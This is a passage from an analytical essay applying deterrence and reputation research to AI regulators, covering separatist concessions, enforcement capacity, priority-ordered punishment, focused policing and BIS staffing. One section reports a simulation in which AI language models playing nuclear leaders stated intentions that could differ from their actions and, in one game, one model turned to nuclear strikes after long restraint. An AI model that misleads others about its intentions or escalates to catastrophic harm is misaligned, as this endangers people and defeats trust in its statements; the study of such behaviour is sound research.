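The point about motives also applies to regulators. Entrants learn nothing from an early fight in the chain-store model, because weak stores fight too. Developers may discount a case that a new agency seems to have brought for show. They should learn more from a case the agency badly wanted to win for its own sake.

### When a fight lowers expectations

Schelling's argument implies that fighting at least preserves a reputation for resolve. Joshua Schwartz disputes this in *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022). A costly war can make the public and its leaders weary of fighting, and so less willing to fight the next one. Foreign governments can see this weariness and lower their estimates of the country's resolve. Better messaging would not help much, because the lower estimates are correct.

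Schwartz used experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, statistics on party manifestos and military disputes, and case studies of the First World War and the first Iraq War. He found that backing down does damage a reputation for resolve when other things are equal, so he disagrees with Press and Mercer. But war-weariness can damage it as much or more. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), he expects weariness to be more likely when a war aims at regime change, involves few direct security interests, costs a great deal, or ends in defeat. Vietnam met all four conditions fairly well, if preserving a friendly government in Saigon counts as regime change.

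The article appeared a month into the Iran war and gives two opposite forecasts. Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, thought the war would strengthen American deterrence because nobody would doubt that the United States would act. Schwartz's theory suggested that the war might weaken deterrence, since polls already showed fairly strong opposition to the war. Both could be partly right, because other governments may now think the United States is more willing to start air strikes but less willing to keep fighting.

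A fight can also use up the means to carry out the next threat. In a survey described by Duck of Minerva, respondents ranking ways to deter China always put American conventional forces and alliances at the top. Standing firm against other rivals ranked lower, and it fell sharply when the question mentioned that it would weaken those forces.

War-weariness makes some of the drops in the accounting rule negative. The deterrer in the earlier example loses 6 by punishing in the case itself, has 20 onlookers, and loses 5 from each further challenge. If a long and unpopular case leaves each onlooker 2 percentage points more likely to challenge than if the deterrer had let it pass, the expected number of challenges rises by 0.4. The deterrer then loses another 2 by punishing, for a total of 8. This might happen to a regulator if an appeal lasted four years and persuaded legislators never to fund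 another.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Observers learn about a deterrer when it stands firm, but the deterrer may also come to expect its next opponent to be more cautious, which makes standing firm again less risky. The opponent can work this out, which gives it another reason to give way. Beliefs like these, about what someone else believes, are called higher-order beliefs.

In *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021) estimated that higher-order beliefs (beliefs about beliefs) accounted for 40% to 70% of the reputational effects in a survey experiment. The respondents were what they call quasi-elites, a stand-in for real decision-makers. If a firm stand made observers 20 points more confident that a state would stand firm again, for example, 8 to 14 of those points would come from higher-order beliefs. The proportion could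 be quite different in other settings.

The same paper describes how such beliefs misled Khrushchev. He had exaggerated Soviet strength in the years before the Berlin crisis, and American talk of a "missile gap" convinced him that the Americans believed they were behind, so he escalated over Berlin. They didn't believe it, and they let him know by leaking intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. Khrushchev then backed down, which required no change in the actual balance of missiles.

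Higher-order beliefs probably carry over less easily to onlookers than to the original opponent. After a regulator wins a case against one developer, both know that the other remembers it. A second developer may have followed the case, but if the regulator doesn't know that, the regulator has no reason to expect more caution from the second developer. The second developer may still learn that the regulator is tough, but the case won't have the part of its effect that depends on mutual expectations.

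Even when two sides take each other's threats seriously, they may not hold back. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three AI language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its action, which could be different. Payne reports that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict, but this rests on three games in which a model played a copy of itself:

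| Model playing itself | Credibility on both sides | First reached the nuclear level | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The two GPT-5.2 players never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as alerts, and the pair with the lowest credibility escalated soonest, so credibility alone explains little here. In another game, GPT-5.2 spent 18 turns building a record of restraint. On the last turn, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's unfulfilled threats and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 was about to lose and chose nuclear strikes. Its record no longer predicted its behavior because the deadline had changed what it stood to lose. These results are evidence about how these models behave, not about how states do.

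### Three AI cases

None of these researchers studied AI regulators, so what follows is reasoning from their findings.

Suppose an American regulator heavily fines a US laboratory for publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A Chinese laboratory such as Moonshot would learn little about its own chance of a fine, since the regulator may have no way to collect one, and a different agency might handle any other penalty. But punishing a successful domestic company is politically painful, much as firing the air traffic controllers was for Reagan. Moonshot might reasonably conclude that the US government cares enough about dangerous weights to hurt its own industry, and that it would use whatever means it had against a foreign firm.

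An American laboratory would probably learn less from seeing a Chinese laboratory punished than a Chinese laboratory would learn from seeing an American one punished. Few American voters would object to sanctions on a Chinese laboratory, so the sanctions would be little evidence of whether the government would accept the much greater political damage of punishing a company at home.

A chip seller's fine should matter even less to a model developer, at least for now, because BIS does not enforce the laws on models, and the issue and the kind of evidence also differ. A cloud company that rents out chips would have more to learn from the fine, because BIS might penalize it next. A developer would have more reason to pay attention if Congress put a model regulator inside the Commerce Department alongside BIS, because the two might then share lawyers and answer to the same secretary. But a developer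 could still think itself safer than a chip distributor if government agencies relied on its models, since punishing it would hurt the government more.

A change of administration should reset part of the record, and how much depends on who made the decisions. If a president personally decides which chips may go to China, companies have good reason to judge the next president afresh. If career staff bring routine cases under a detailed statute, a new president changes less, unless the administration replaces the staff or cuts their budget. In the first experiment by Renshon and colleagues, a country kept 28 of 51 points after losing a leader with complete control over foreign policy, though regulators may keep more or less. A reputation for weakness can also survive, and a tougher new administration might then have to punish several developers before the others believed that the agency had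 changed.

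## Evidence from deterrers with many challengers

Most of the evidence so far comes from pairs of states, or from people judging a single state. A government that faces separatists is in a position closer to an AI regulator's, because the country's other ethnic groups can watch how it treats the first one to demand self-rule. There may be many such groups. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) counted 22 active movements in India in 2012 and 16 in Italy in *SDM*, their data set on self-determination movements.

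### Why governments refuse

The political scientist Barbara Walter applied the chain-store model to these governments. *Building Reputation* (Walter 2006) argued that a government refuses early demands, even if that leads to war, when many other groups could make demands later. Her book *Reputation and Civil War* (2009) interprets Indonesia's wars in East Timor and Aceh this way. In her account, the government fought to show its other minorities that they would suffer if they tried to secede, not because it valued the two territories themselves.

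Walter tested the argument with data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. For each movement, she recorded the government's largest concession on a scale of 0 (nothing), 1 (some reform, but not over territory), 2 (territorial autonomy) and 3 (independence). She used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of future challengers. She also estimated the value of the land that other minorities might claim, and controlled for the value of the land already in dispute, the government's military strength, its level of democracy and the length of the conflict. Her main analysis covered 86 movements.

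Governments conceded less where there were more ethnic groups. Each extra group lowered a government's tendency to concede by 0.10 on the statistical model's scale, so five extra groups would lower a 41% chance of conceding something to about 23%. Walter also found that governments which refused one challenger were significantly less likely to face a second or third. The refusal may have deterred later challengers, but strong governments can refuse more easily and are also more dangerous to challenge, so some of those challengers might have stayed away anyway.

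### A recount of the concessions

Sambanis and colleagues doubted the data. They identified 464 movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012, more than double the number in earlier lists, which had missed many peaceful movements and many in rich democracies. They also thought that Walter had overlooked concessions. Among the 51 movements for which both data sets recorded whether there were concessions, Walter had found none in 59% of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues found none in only 4%. For example, Walter had listed the Nagas and the Eritreans as receiving nothing, although India had given the Nagas their own state in 1963 and the Eritreans had won independence from Ethiopia.

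Part of the gap comes from a generous definition of concessions. Sambanis and colleagues counted modest decentralisation in Brittany and a 1977 agreement on Cyprus that nobody carried out. But when they counted only major concessions that governments had largely implemented, the share with none rose to just 16%.

When they put their own records into Walter's model, the effect of each extra ethnic group shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, or to −0.01 under the stricter definition, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. In a fresh sample of 101 movements, governments with more ethnic groups instead conceded slightly more, although this was statistically significant only under the stricter definition. Even with Walter's records, leaving out India halved the effect.

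This is a serious problem for Walter's claim about governments, but less so for the idea behind it, because the number of ethnic groups is a crude measure of how many onlookers a government worries about. Most groups in a diverse country may never demand anything. Sambanis and colleagues accept that governments may care about precedents under narrower conditions. They suggest that independence for Puerto Rico would not necessarily set a precedent for Texas or Hawaii, because those are US states and Puerto Rico is not.

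### Whether other groups follow

Governments may fear onlookers too much or too little, so the behaviour of the other groups needs separate evidence. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (Walter 2006) examined ethnic groups between 1940 and 2000. It found that a group was significantly more likely to seek self-determination if the government had already given in to another group, and also if the government was unlikely to face further challengers. But *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?* (Forsberg 2013) found that after the Cold War, groups were no more likely to fight when others nearby had won territorial concessions.

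Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, tried to explain the disagreement. They followed 723 ethnic groups in 120 states from 1946 to 2013 and examined each group's chance of starting a territorial civil war, defined as one with at least 25 battle deaths in a year after at least two years without fighting. They excluded countries with only two groups because there is no third group to watch. They also distinguished concessions that followed a rebellion from those that didn't, and onlookers who had a share of power from those who had none.

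| | Walter | Forsberg | Bormann and Savun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1940–2000 | 1989–2004 | 1946–2013 |
| Onlookers | Disproportionately groups that already faced discrimination | A broader set of groups, treated alike | A broader set, divided by access to power |
| Concessions | Self-rule, with or without a rebellion | Self-rule after a rebellion | Self-rule or a share of central government, before and after a rebellion |
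| Finding | Other groups more likely to fight | No effect | Other groups more likely to fight, but only after a rebellion and only if they lacked power |

Forsberg's choice of onlookers and period can explain her result, but the type of concession can't, because she counted only concessions that followed rebellions, the kind Bormann and Savun found to be dangerous. Groups that already had autonomy or a place in government did not react to another group's gains, so including them lowers the average reaction. Grants of autonomy also led to further rebellions mostly before 1990, and Forsberg's data begin in 1989. Walter's data had the opposite bias, because they contained many of the groups excluded from power, which react most.

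Bormann and Savun's estimates imply that a group with neither autonomy nor a place in government had about 15 times the odds of starting a war in the first year after another group had won autonomy by fighting. Because such wars are rare, the chance rose by only a little more than 2.5 percentage points. A government facing four such groups could expect about 0.1 extra wars that year. It would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of ending the war it was already fighting, and Bormann and Savun accept that conceding may still be the lesser evil.

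The effect of a concession had almost disappeared after ten years, partly because Bormann and Savun assumed in their measure that a concession's weight halves every three years. The main results held under most of the other rates of decay they tried.

### What the onlookers learned

Bormann and Savun found no increase in rebellions after governments made concessions to peaceful groups. They argue that onlookers copy the method that worked, rather than simply learning that the government is weak. Walter's theory can be read as predicting that a concession to a peaceful group would encourage onlookers at least as much as a concession to rebels, since a government that gives way without a fight appears weak.

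In the 1950s, Prime Minister Nehru's government redrew India's internal borders for several language movements, but it dealt only with moderates who had rejected violence. More movements followed, and they were largely peaceful. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent movements spread across the north-east. In 1989, a leader of the Bodo, an ethnic group in that region, said that the central government negotiated only with groups that showed their force, and listed three earlier accords as evidence.

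The statistical evidence for this distinction is weaker than the Indian case. For autonomy, the difference between peaceful and post-war concessions was significant only on a lenient, one-sided test. The analysis also counted only wars as outcomes, so peaceful concessions may have led to many more peaceful demands that the results would not show.

Governments that defeated a rebel group but then gave it autonomy, perhaps to prevent another war, were especially likely to face new rebellions. Other groups might conclude that they could gain autonomy by fighting even if they lost. A regulator might give the same impression if it won a case against an AI developer and then, to restore good relations, granted the exemption the developer had sought by breaking the rule.

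Fighting also has effects that the chain-store model leaves out. In Bormann and Savun's data, a group's odds of rebelling were about twice as high if the government was already fighting someone else. In *A Slippery Slope*, Bormann and Hammond (2016) argue that one war can give other groups both a motive, such as anger at repression, and an opportunity, because the state is too weak to stop them.

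In another result that seems to favour Walter, the more ethnic groups a country had, the less likely each was to rebel. If the model uses natural logarithms, as such models usually do, doubling the number of groups cut each group's odds of rebelling by roughly 80%. Bormann and Savun note that Walter predicted this, because groups should expect a government with many potential challengers to be stubborn. But if Sambanis and colleagues are right that such governments concede slightly more, the groups may have had less to rebel about. We can't tell from the number of groups alone whether toughness or generosity kept the peace.

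### States with several rivals

States can also have many opponents at once. In *Multiple Audiences and Reputation Building in International Conflicts*, Clare and Danilovic (2010) ask whether a challenger starts conflicts because of its own reputation, rather than looking at the deterrer's past. They take no side on whether reputation matters in bargaining. They found support for the idea that a challenger's own reputation matters in strategic rivalries between 1816 and 1999, where the number of issues a state had open with third parties was an important factor in whether it started and escalated a conflict.

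This makes a challenge harder to interpret. A state may pick a fight because it thinks its opponent is weak or because it wants to impress a different rival, and in the second case it could challenge even a deterrer with an excellent reputation. Similarly, a large AI developer that answers to California, New York and Brussels might fight a New York fine that would be cheaper to pay, so that the other two expect resistance, and New York would be wrong to conclude that it looked weak.

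### The chain-store game in the laboratory

In laboratory games, researchers can vary only the number of challengers, which they can't do with historical data, although the stakes are small and the players are usually students.

In Jung, Kagel and Levin's *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing* (1994), one player acted as a monopolist and met eight entrants in turn. Some monopolists were weak and others strong, like the weak and tough stores in Kreps and Wilson's model. Many weak monopolists fought all the early entrants, as the theory of reputation predicts, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists. Players in those sessions may still have doubted that a monopolist would accept entry, since nobody could be sure how a stranger would behave. Jung and colleagues nevertheless rejected several of the model's more exact predictions.

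In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (2011), Tingley and Walter used the same game to test whether the number of entrants matters. Students at Princeton played with either four entrants or eight. Entrants knew that one defender in three was strong, but not which ones. A weak defender earned 300 points if the entrant stayed out, 160 if it gave way to an entry and 70 if it fought. A weak defender therefore lost 90 points by fighting and gained 140 if the next entrant stayed out. Fighting breaks even if it keeps the next entrant out 90 ÷ 140, or 64%, of the time, so the model predicts that about 36% of entrants will come in once weak defenders start to vary their response.

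The next table compares the predictions with what the students did, as long as the defender had not yet backed down.

| | Prediction with four entrants | Prediction with eight entrants | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entrant comes in | About 36% of the time | Never | More than 80% of the time with four, and about as often with eight |
| Weak defender fights the first entrant | Sometimes | Always | Less than half the time in both, and less often with eight |
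| Weak defender fights late entrants | Less and less often | Less and less often | Often, until the second-to-last entrant |

Weak defenders facing eight entrants were 24 percentage points less likely to fight the first one than those facing four, whereas the model predicts they would be more likely to fight. Entry in the second and third rounds was somewhat lower with eight entrants than with four, as expected, but the difference was much smaller than the model predicts.

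Whether any later entrant would follow mattered a great deal. In a separate one-round experiment, weak defenders fought just 8% of the time, so the students who fought in the longer games mostly did not do so for pleasure. They seem to have understood that a reputation is useful while someone is still watching, but not how much more useful it is with seven onlookers than with three. One student advised future players to fight in the first three rounds and give way in the fourth, when nobody would see the result.

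Reputations did work. Entrants challenged more often after they had seen a defender back down, and weak defenders who fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones. More of them fought early as they gained practice. Even so, after four rounds of practice, weak defenders with eight entrants gave way to the first about half the time, and nearly half the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained that they gave way every time because it earned them 160 points, while fighting earned 70.

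These students knew the payoffs and the number of rounds, and every entrant saw the defender's full record. No official has such a clear view of regulation. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) object that Jung and colleagues simplified the players' choices so much that the results are weak evidence about real markets. The objection applies equally to Tingley and Walter, who copied the design. The experiments are more convincing as evidence of what people fail to do. Many Princeton students ignored the future in a game that lasted under an hour, so some agency heads may also settle a case because settling is cheaper this year.

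### From separatists to AI developers

The work on separatists suggests something that studies of two parties can't show, which is that a deterrer should worry about onlookers who want what the challenger won and have no peaceful way to get it. A developer with a lawful route to an exemption has little reason to copy a rival's defiance. A regulator could therefore follow Nehru's example by granting reasonable exemptions to firms that apply for them and refusing them to any firm that has broken the rule first.

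But AI developers compete for the same customers, so when one skips a safety test and releases its model early, its rivals may lose sales. Separatists mostly don't compete with one another, and a region usually loses nothing when another on the far side of the country wins autonomy. The developer that could gain $10 million from a violation and faces a $40 million penalty complies if it now sees a 30% chance of punishment, because its threshold is 25%. If a rival's untested model would take another $5 million from the developer unless it also released early, it has $15 million to gain by breaking the rule. The threshold rises to 37.5%, so the developer breaks the rule even though its opinion of the regulator hasn't changed.

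Competition can help the regulator too. If the regulator forces the rival to withdraw the model, the $5 million threat disappears, and the developer has less to gain from a violation even if it has learned nothing about the regulator's resolve. Rivals also have a reason to report each other.

Firms can also move much faster than separatists. Sambanis and colleagues found that the movements that turned violent took more than six years on average to do so. A government that made a damaging concession often had time to repair its reputation before the next group took up arms. The best open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by only months. If a regulator takes two years to win a case, several other developers may face the same choice in the meantime, able to learn only that the regulator has opened a case.

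Challengers may also move together. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024) models a regime that wants to deter uprisings. In the model, the value of the regime's reputation depends almost entirely on how uncertain people are about what others will do. Without enough of that uncertainty, the advantage of acting together matters more than the regime's record. Similarly, five developers that each expect the other four to release untested models in the same month might pay little attention to how the regulator treated a sixth developer the year before.

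## When the deterrer cannot punish everyone

If five developers release untested models in the same month, a regulator with two teams of lawyers can take only two of them to court. The chain-store models leave out this limit, but real deterrers run short of soldiers, investigators or money.

The limit raises c, the cost of punishing, in the accounting rule. In the earlier example, the punishment had to prevent 1.2 further challenges to be worthwhile. If the investigators had to give up a different case with a net value of 6 that they could have won, the punishment would have to prevent 2.4.

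### Conceding to one challenger to deter another

Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, argued that a deterrer with limited resources and several challengers may deter more by giving way to one of them. The idea is at least as old as Machiavelli, who warned rulers against giving way, but only those with a single enemy. He advised a ruler with several enemies to give some possessions to one of them, to win him over and split the alliance.

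In Treisman's model, a deterrer faces two challengers in turn and demands a payment, t, from each. A challenger can pay or refuse. If it refuses, the deterrer can let the matter go or fight, which costs each side k. A strong deterrer that fights also collects t, while a weak one collects nothing. The challengers know only the probability, p, that the deterrer is strong. A strong deterrer that has already fought the first challenger would collect only t ÷ a from the second, where a is greater than 1, because fighting tires it.

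Suppose t is 15, k is 10, p is 80% and a is 2. A strong deterrer that fights the first challenger collects 15 and loses 10, for a gain of 5. If it then fought the second, it would collect only 7.5 and lose another 10, so it would not fight again. The second challenger knows this and refuses to pay, so the deterrer ends up with 5.

If the deterrer lets the first challenger go, it keeps its strength. Fighting the second would now bring in 15 at a cost of 10, so the threat is credible. The second challenger sees an 80% chance of losing 25, an expected loss of 20, and prefers to pay 15. The deterrer ends up with 15. A weak deterrer also does best by letting the first challenger go, so the second challenger learns nothing from the concession and still thinks the deterrer is probably strong.

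| What deters the second challenger | Condition | Range of t when k is 10, p is 80% and a is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Being ready to fight the first, if fighting is not tiring | k ≤ t ≤ kp ÷ (1 − p) | 10 to 40 |
| Being ready to fight the first, if fighting is tiring | ak ≤ t ≤ akp ÷ (a − p) | None |
| Conceding to the first, if fighting is tiring | k ≤ t ≤ the smaller of 2ak and kp ÷ (1 − p) | 10 to 40 |

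If a fight weakened the deterrer only slightly, with a at 1.2, fighting could work for demands between 12 and 24, and conceding could work for demands between 10 and 24. Where both could work, the outcome depends on what the challengers expect, and the theory does not determine what they expect. Conceding also requires p to be at least one half, so it cannot work for a regulator that most developers already think is weak.

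Treisman found, surprisingly, that the case for conceding to the current challenger is stronger when the next one is more willing to fight, because even a strong deterrer would save its strength for the next fight. He thought the model less relevant to a monopolist with many small markets, which has the resources for many fights. A regulator that sends out routine fines is in the monopolist's position, while one that expects years of litigation against a large AI developer is closer to Treisman's deterrer.

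### Britain and Spain

Treisman's main historical case is Britain's treatment of the United States. In 1895 President Grover Cleveland threatened to resist any British occupation of land that both Venezuela and British Guiana claimed. A few years later the United States threatened to abandon a treaty with Britain and build a Central American canal, and in 1902 Theodore Roosevelt sent cavalry to the disputed border between Alaska and Canada. Britain gave way each time. The *Saturday Review*, a British newspaper, warned that "perpetual surrender only means further demands".

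France did not draw that lesson, or at least did not act on it. When French and British expeditions met at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, two years after Britain had given way over Venezuela, the Royal Navy mobilised and France backed down. Treisman argues that other powers had no reason to think Britain irresolute, because a war with the United States would have harmed Britain far more than losing the disputed land, and even a resolute government would have avoided it.

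Treisman offered the case as an illustration, not a test, and it has gaps. He points to the strain of the Boer War, which drew 300,000 British troops to South Africa, but that war began in 1899, after the concession over Venezuela, and so can't explain it. France may have backed down simply because its navy was weaker, as Daryl Press would expect. Even so, the case counts against the idea that any public retreat invites a challenge from the next rival.

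Spain took the opposite course. In the early 1600s the Duke of Lerma, the king's chief minister, had made peace with England, signed a truce with the Dutch and arranged a marriage alliance with France, but after 1618 his successors fought to protect Spain's reputation wherever someone challenged it. The president of the Council of Finance said in 1625 that the lack of money was serious but that preserving reputation was more important. Fifty years of war followed, in which Spain's enemies united against it and its own subjects rebelled. The wars contributed to Spain's decline, as did plague, drought and economic depression.

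A deterrer can also decide in advance what to give up. In 1934 Neville Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, proposed spending less on defending the empire in order to build an air force that could deter Hitler. He suggested no longer defending the naval base at Singapore. He lost the argument, and Britain kept trying to deter Germany, Italy and Japan with forces that its own military chiefs thought too small for all three.

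### How violations protect one another

Treisman's challengers come one at a time. When many parties break a rule at once, each violation also lowers the risk for everyone else.

Suppose a regulator can punish two of ten possible offenders a year. Each would gain 30 from a violation and lose 100 if punished. If all ten offend and the regulator picks two at random, each has a 20% chance of punishment and an expected loss of 20. That is less than the gain of 30, so all ten go ahead. But if only one offended, it would be certain to be punished and lose 100.

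| Number who offend | Chance of punishment for each | Expected cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100 |
| 4 | 50% | 50 |
| 6 | 33% | 33 |
| 7 | 29% | 29 |
| 10 | 20% | 20 |

Offending is worthwhile only if at least seven people do it, so someone who expects six or more others to offend will offend too, and someone who expects five or fewer will comply. Universal violation and universal compliance are therefore both stable under the same law and with the same staff. The regulator punishes two offenders every year without reducing violations when everyone offends, and punishes nobody when everyone complies. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009), in *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, used game theory and computer simulations to study how enforcement can tip a group from violation to compliance.

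A temporary increase in capacity is one way to do it. If the regulator could punish four offenders a year, the expected cost to each would be 40 even if all ten offended, so they would all stop. Capacity for three would leave them indifferent. The regulator could then return to two cases a year, and compliance would last as long as nobody expected six or more others to start offending again. Cutting capacity to one case would make compliance more fragile, because four offenders would be enough to make offending worthwhile.

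### Punishing in a published order

Kleiman and Kilmer found that concentrating punishment can tip a group into compliance with less punishment than random enforcement needs, especially if warnings come first. Kleiman called this strategy "dynamic concentration." As *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* describes it, the authorities warn potential violators and then punish a few quickly and heavily, so that the rest expect the same.

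A published priority order is the extreme form of this idea. Suppose the regulator numbers the ten offenders and promises to punish the two highest on the list who offend. Numbers 1 and 2 are certain to be punished if they offend, whatever the others do. Each would lose 100 to gain 30, so both comply. Number 3 would be safe if both of them offended, but it can work out that they won't and that it would therefore be punished. It complies too, as does number 4, and the same reasoning applies down to number 10. The regulator deters all ten and punishes no one, with the same capacity that deterred none of them when it punished at random.

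In theory, the regulator needs capacity for only one case, because each offender in turn would be first in line. Capacity for a second case is a reserve, which the regulator will probably need.

### What can break the order

An offender may defy the regulator whatever the threat, because it is ideological, desperate or beyond the reach of the penalty. Punishing one such offender uses up one of the regulator's two cases, and the remaining case still deters everyone else. If two such offenders are at the top of the list, punishing them uses up both cases, and the other eight can offend without being punished. If the two are at the bottom, the first eight comply and the regulator can still punish both defiers.

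Undetected violations are a harder problem. If the regulator notices only half of all violations, number 1 has an expected cost of 50, which is still above 30, and the same reasoning applies to everyone below it on the list. If the regulator notices fewer than 30%, the list has no effect, however many lawyers the regulator has. The regulator may also see the damage without knowing who caused it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) models this problem for cyberattacks and finds that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them do, because the more aggressive attacker draws suspicion away from the others.

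Offenders might also defy the regulator together. If all ten offend, they gain 300 in total, and numbers 1 and 2 lose 200 in penalties. Those two would each end up 70 worse off, so neither would join without compensation. But the other eight could pay them 70 each and still have 100 left to share. AI developers might do something similar through a joint legal fund. If the regulator could punish three offenders, the penalties would total 300 and the group would have nothing left to share.

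The order also depends on what offenders believe about one another. Number 10 complies only because it expects most of the nine above it to comply. If it thinks each of them has a 10% chance of offending by mistake, there is a 77% chance that at most one will, which would leave the regulator able to punish number 10, so it complies. If it thinks each has a 30% chance, that 77% drops to 20%, and it offends. Number 1 needs much less confidence. Even if it expects all the others to offend and thinks the regulator may ignore the list and choose at random, it complies if it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the list is genuine.

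Finally, those at the top need assurance that the regulator won't punish them if they comply. If number 1 thinks it has a 75% chance of being punished even when it complies, offending adds only 25 to its expected penalty, which is less than the 30 it would gain.

### Gangs in Boston

Police forces have tried a looser version of this strategy, known as focused deterrence. They concentrate punishment on a few named offenders or acts and warn the people concerned directly. In Boston's Operation Ceasefire, which began in the mid-1990s, officials met gang members and told them that further shootings would bring a crackdown on the whole gang. They also offered help to members who wanted to give up violence.

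Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2019) report in *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* that youth homicides in Boston fell by 63%, a drop that stood out from the trends in 39 other American cities and 29 in New England. A committee of the US National Research Council found the link with the programme compelling, but thought it hard to say how much of the fall the programme had caused, because many things affect youth homicide.

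Boston revived the programme in the mid-2000s, and this time researchers matched the gangs that police targeted with similar untargeted gangs. Shootings involving the targeted gangs fell by 31% relative to the others. Shootings involving untargeted gangs that were rivals or allies of a targeted gang also fell, by 24% relative to their own comparison group. Some of these gangs probably learned from what had happened to the targeted ones. But a gang also has less reason to shoot back when its rival has stopped shooting, so the 24% does not measure the effect of reputation alone.

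Braga and colleagues combined 24 evaluations, 23 of them American. The table shows average effects in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally considered medium.

| Studies | Average reduction in crime |
|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.38 |
| Weaker comparisons, such as with other cities | 0.70 |
| Matched comparisons | 0.19 |
| Programmes aimed at gangs and other groups | 0.66 |
| Programmes aimed at high-risk individuals | 0.20 |
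| Programmes aimed at street drug markets | 0.09 |
| All, adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished | 0.22 |

Studies with better comparisons found smaller effects, and none of the 24 studies assigned people or places at random. Braga had also evaluated several of the programmes himself, including both in Boston. Simanovic, McFarlane and colleagues (2024), in *Focused deterrence*, object that cities tend to start such programmes when violence is unusually high, so violence would often have fallen anyway. They add that many of the studies were too small to be reliable.

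Randomised evidence is still scarce. *Focused deterrence intervention to reduce serious violence* (Boyd, Ralph and Melendez-Torres, April 2026) counted five completed randomised trials, only two of them published. Both published trials had encouraging results. One found less crime among the prolific offenders the police had targeted and, to a lesser extent, among their co-offenders.

A much larger trial, in five English cities, had enrolled 2,976 people by August 2025. According to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence*, the programme ended in March 2026 and the results are due in late 2027. Programme staff found it hard to convey the threat to young people while the courts had long delays, and an AI regulator whose cases take years would have the same difficulty. The trial assigns individuals, not gangs, so it can't properly test whether pressure on a whole group works.

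All these programmes combine threats with help, usually including jobs, housing or treatment, so their success is only partly evidence for deterrence. There is less evidence on warnings alone, though *Insurance Fraud in Korea* cites work by Blais and Bacher in which a written reminder of the penalties for fraud changed how insured people behaved.

### Probation in Hawaii

Hawaii's HOPE programme, which began in 2004, relied on the certainty of punishment. Officials watched people on probation closely, tested them often for drugs and punished every violation quickly, consistently and fairly mildly. *Does Swift, Certain, and Fair 'Work'* (Lattimore and MacKenzie, 2016) describes the early results as promising but not yet proven.

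In 2012, Pamela Lattimore and her colleagues then began a randomised trial of the same model in four counties. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, lists the sites as being in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. *Outcome Findings From the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* (2016) reports that people on HOPE and people on ordinary probation had largely similar arrest rates. In two of the counties, courts revoked probation more often for people on HOPE, and the extra drug tests and warrants cost money. A separate randomised trial in Delaware had similar results. The researchers did not rule out using the model, but in the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage...*, they advise places to consider first how their existing probation system works.

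The trials are good evidence that certain, mild punishment does not always reduce crime, but they are weaker evidence about priority orders because HOPE worked differently. It promised to respond to every violation, which takes a lot of capacity, and it was not designed so that one person's compliance would raise the next person's risk of punishment. No trial has tested whether publishing a priority order makes a whole group comply, and none of the police studies involved companies.

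### Staff for chips and models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has far more violations to pursue than it can handle. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. In July 2026 the head of BIS told a House committee that the enforcement unit had 299 positions, up from 247 in fiscal 2024, and 25 officials stationed overseas (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions, 65 officials overseas, and an increase in the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. An agency asking for money has a motive to stress how busy it is, but the load would be heavy even if the true figure were somewhat lower than 26 cases per agent.

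If the number of cases stayed the same and the number of agents grew in proportion to the unit, the load would fall to about 12 cases per agent. In practice, more agents would also find more violations. The proposed increase is slightly more than a doubling, and in the example, doubling from two cases to four stopped all ten offenders. But nobody knows how close chip smuggling is to a tipping point, and there may be no such point for a smuggler with very large profits.

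Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through higher fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures make this plausible, since BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than the enforcement budget he requested. Treisman acknowledged that his argument for conceding would fail if fighting made a deterrer stronger. But fines strengthen BIS only if Congress spends the money on enforcement. Even then, the agency has to find and train people, and in any one year an agent working on one case is still unavailable for another.

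The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had little time to show how many cases it can run at once, because the Commission could not fine the makers of these models until August 2026. The office has far fewer companies to watch than BIS does, but a single case against a large developer could occupy much of its staff. A developer estimating its own risk would learn more from the number of such cases the office could manage than from the size of its staff.

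### Whom to rank first

The example suggests that defiance is a bad reason to rank a developer high, though regulators might naturally put the most dangerous or most defiant developer first. A US model regulator that put Moonshot first might spend its capacity on a Chinese company that it can't easily fine, while American developers noticed that it had none left to pursue them. The regulator would do better to rank Moonshot low and leave it to agencies with other means, such as control over chips.

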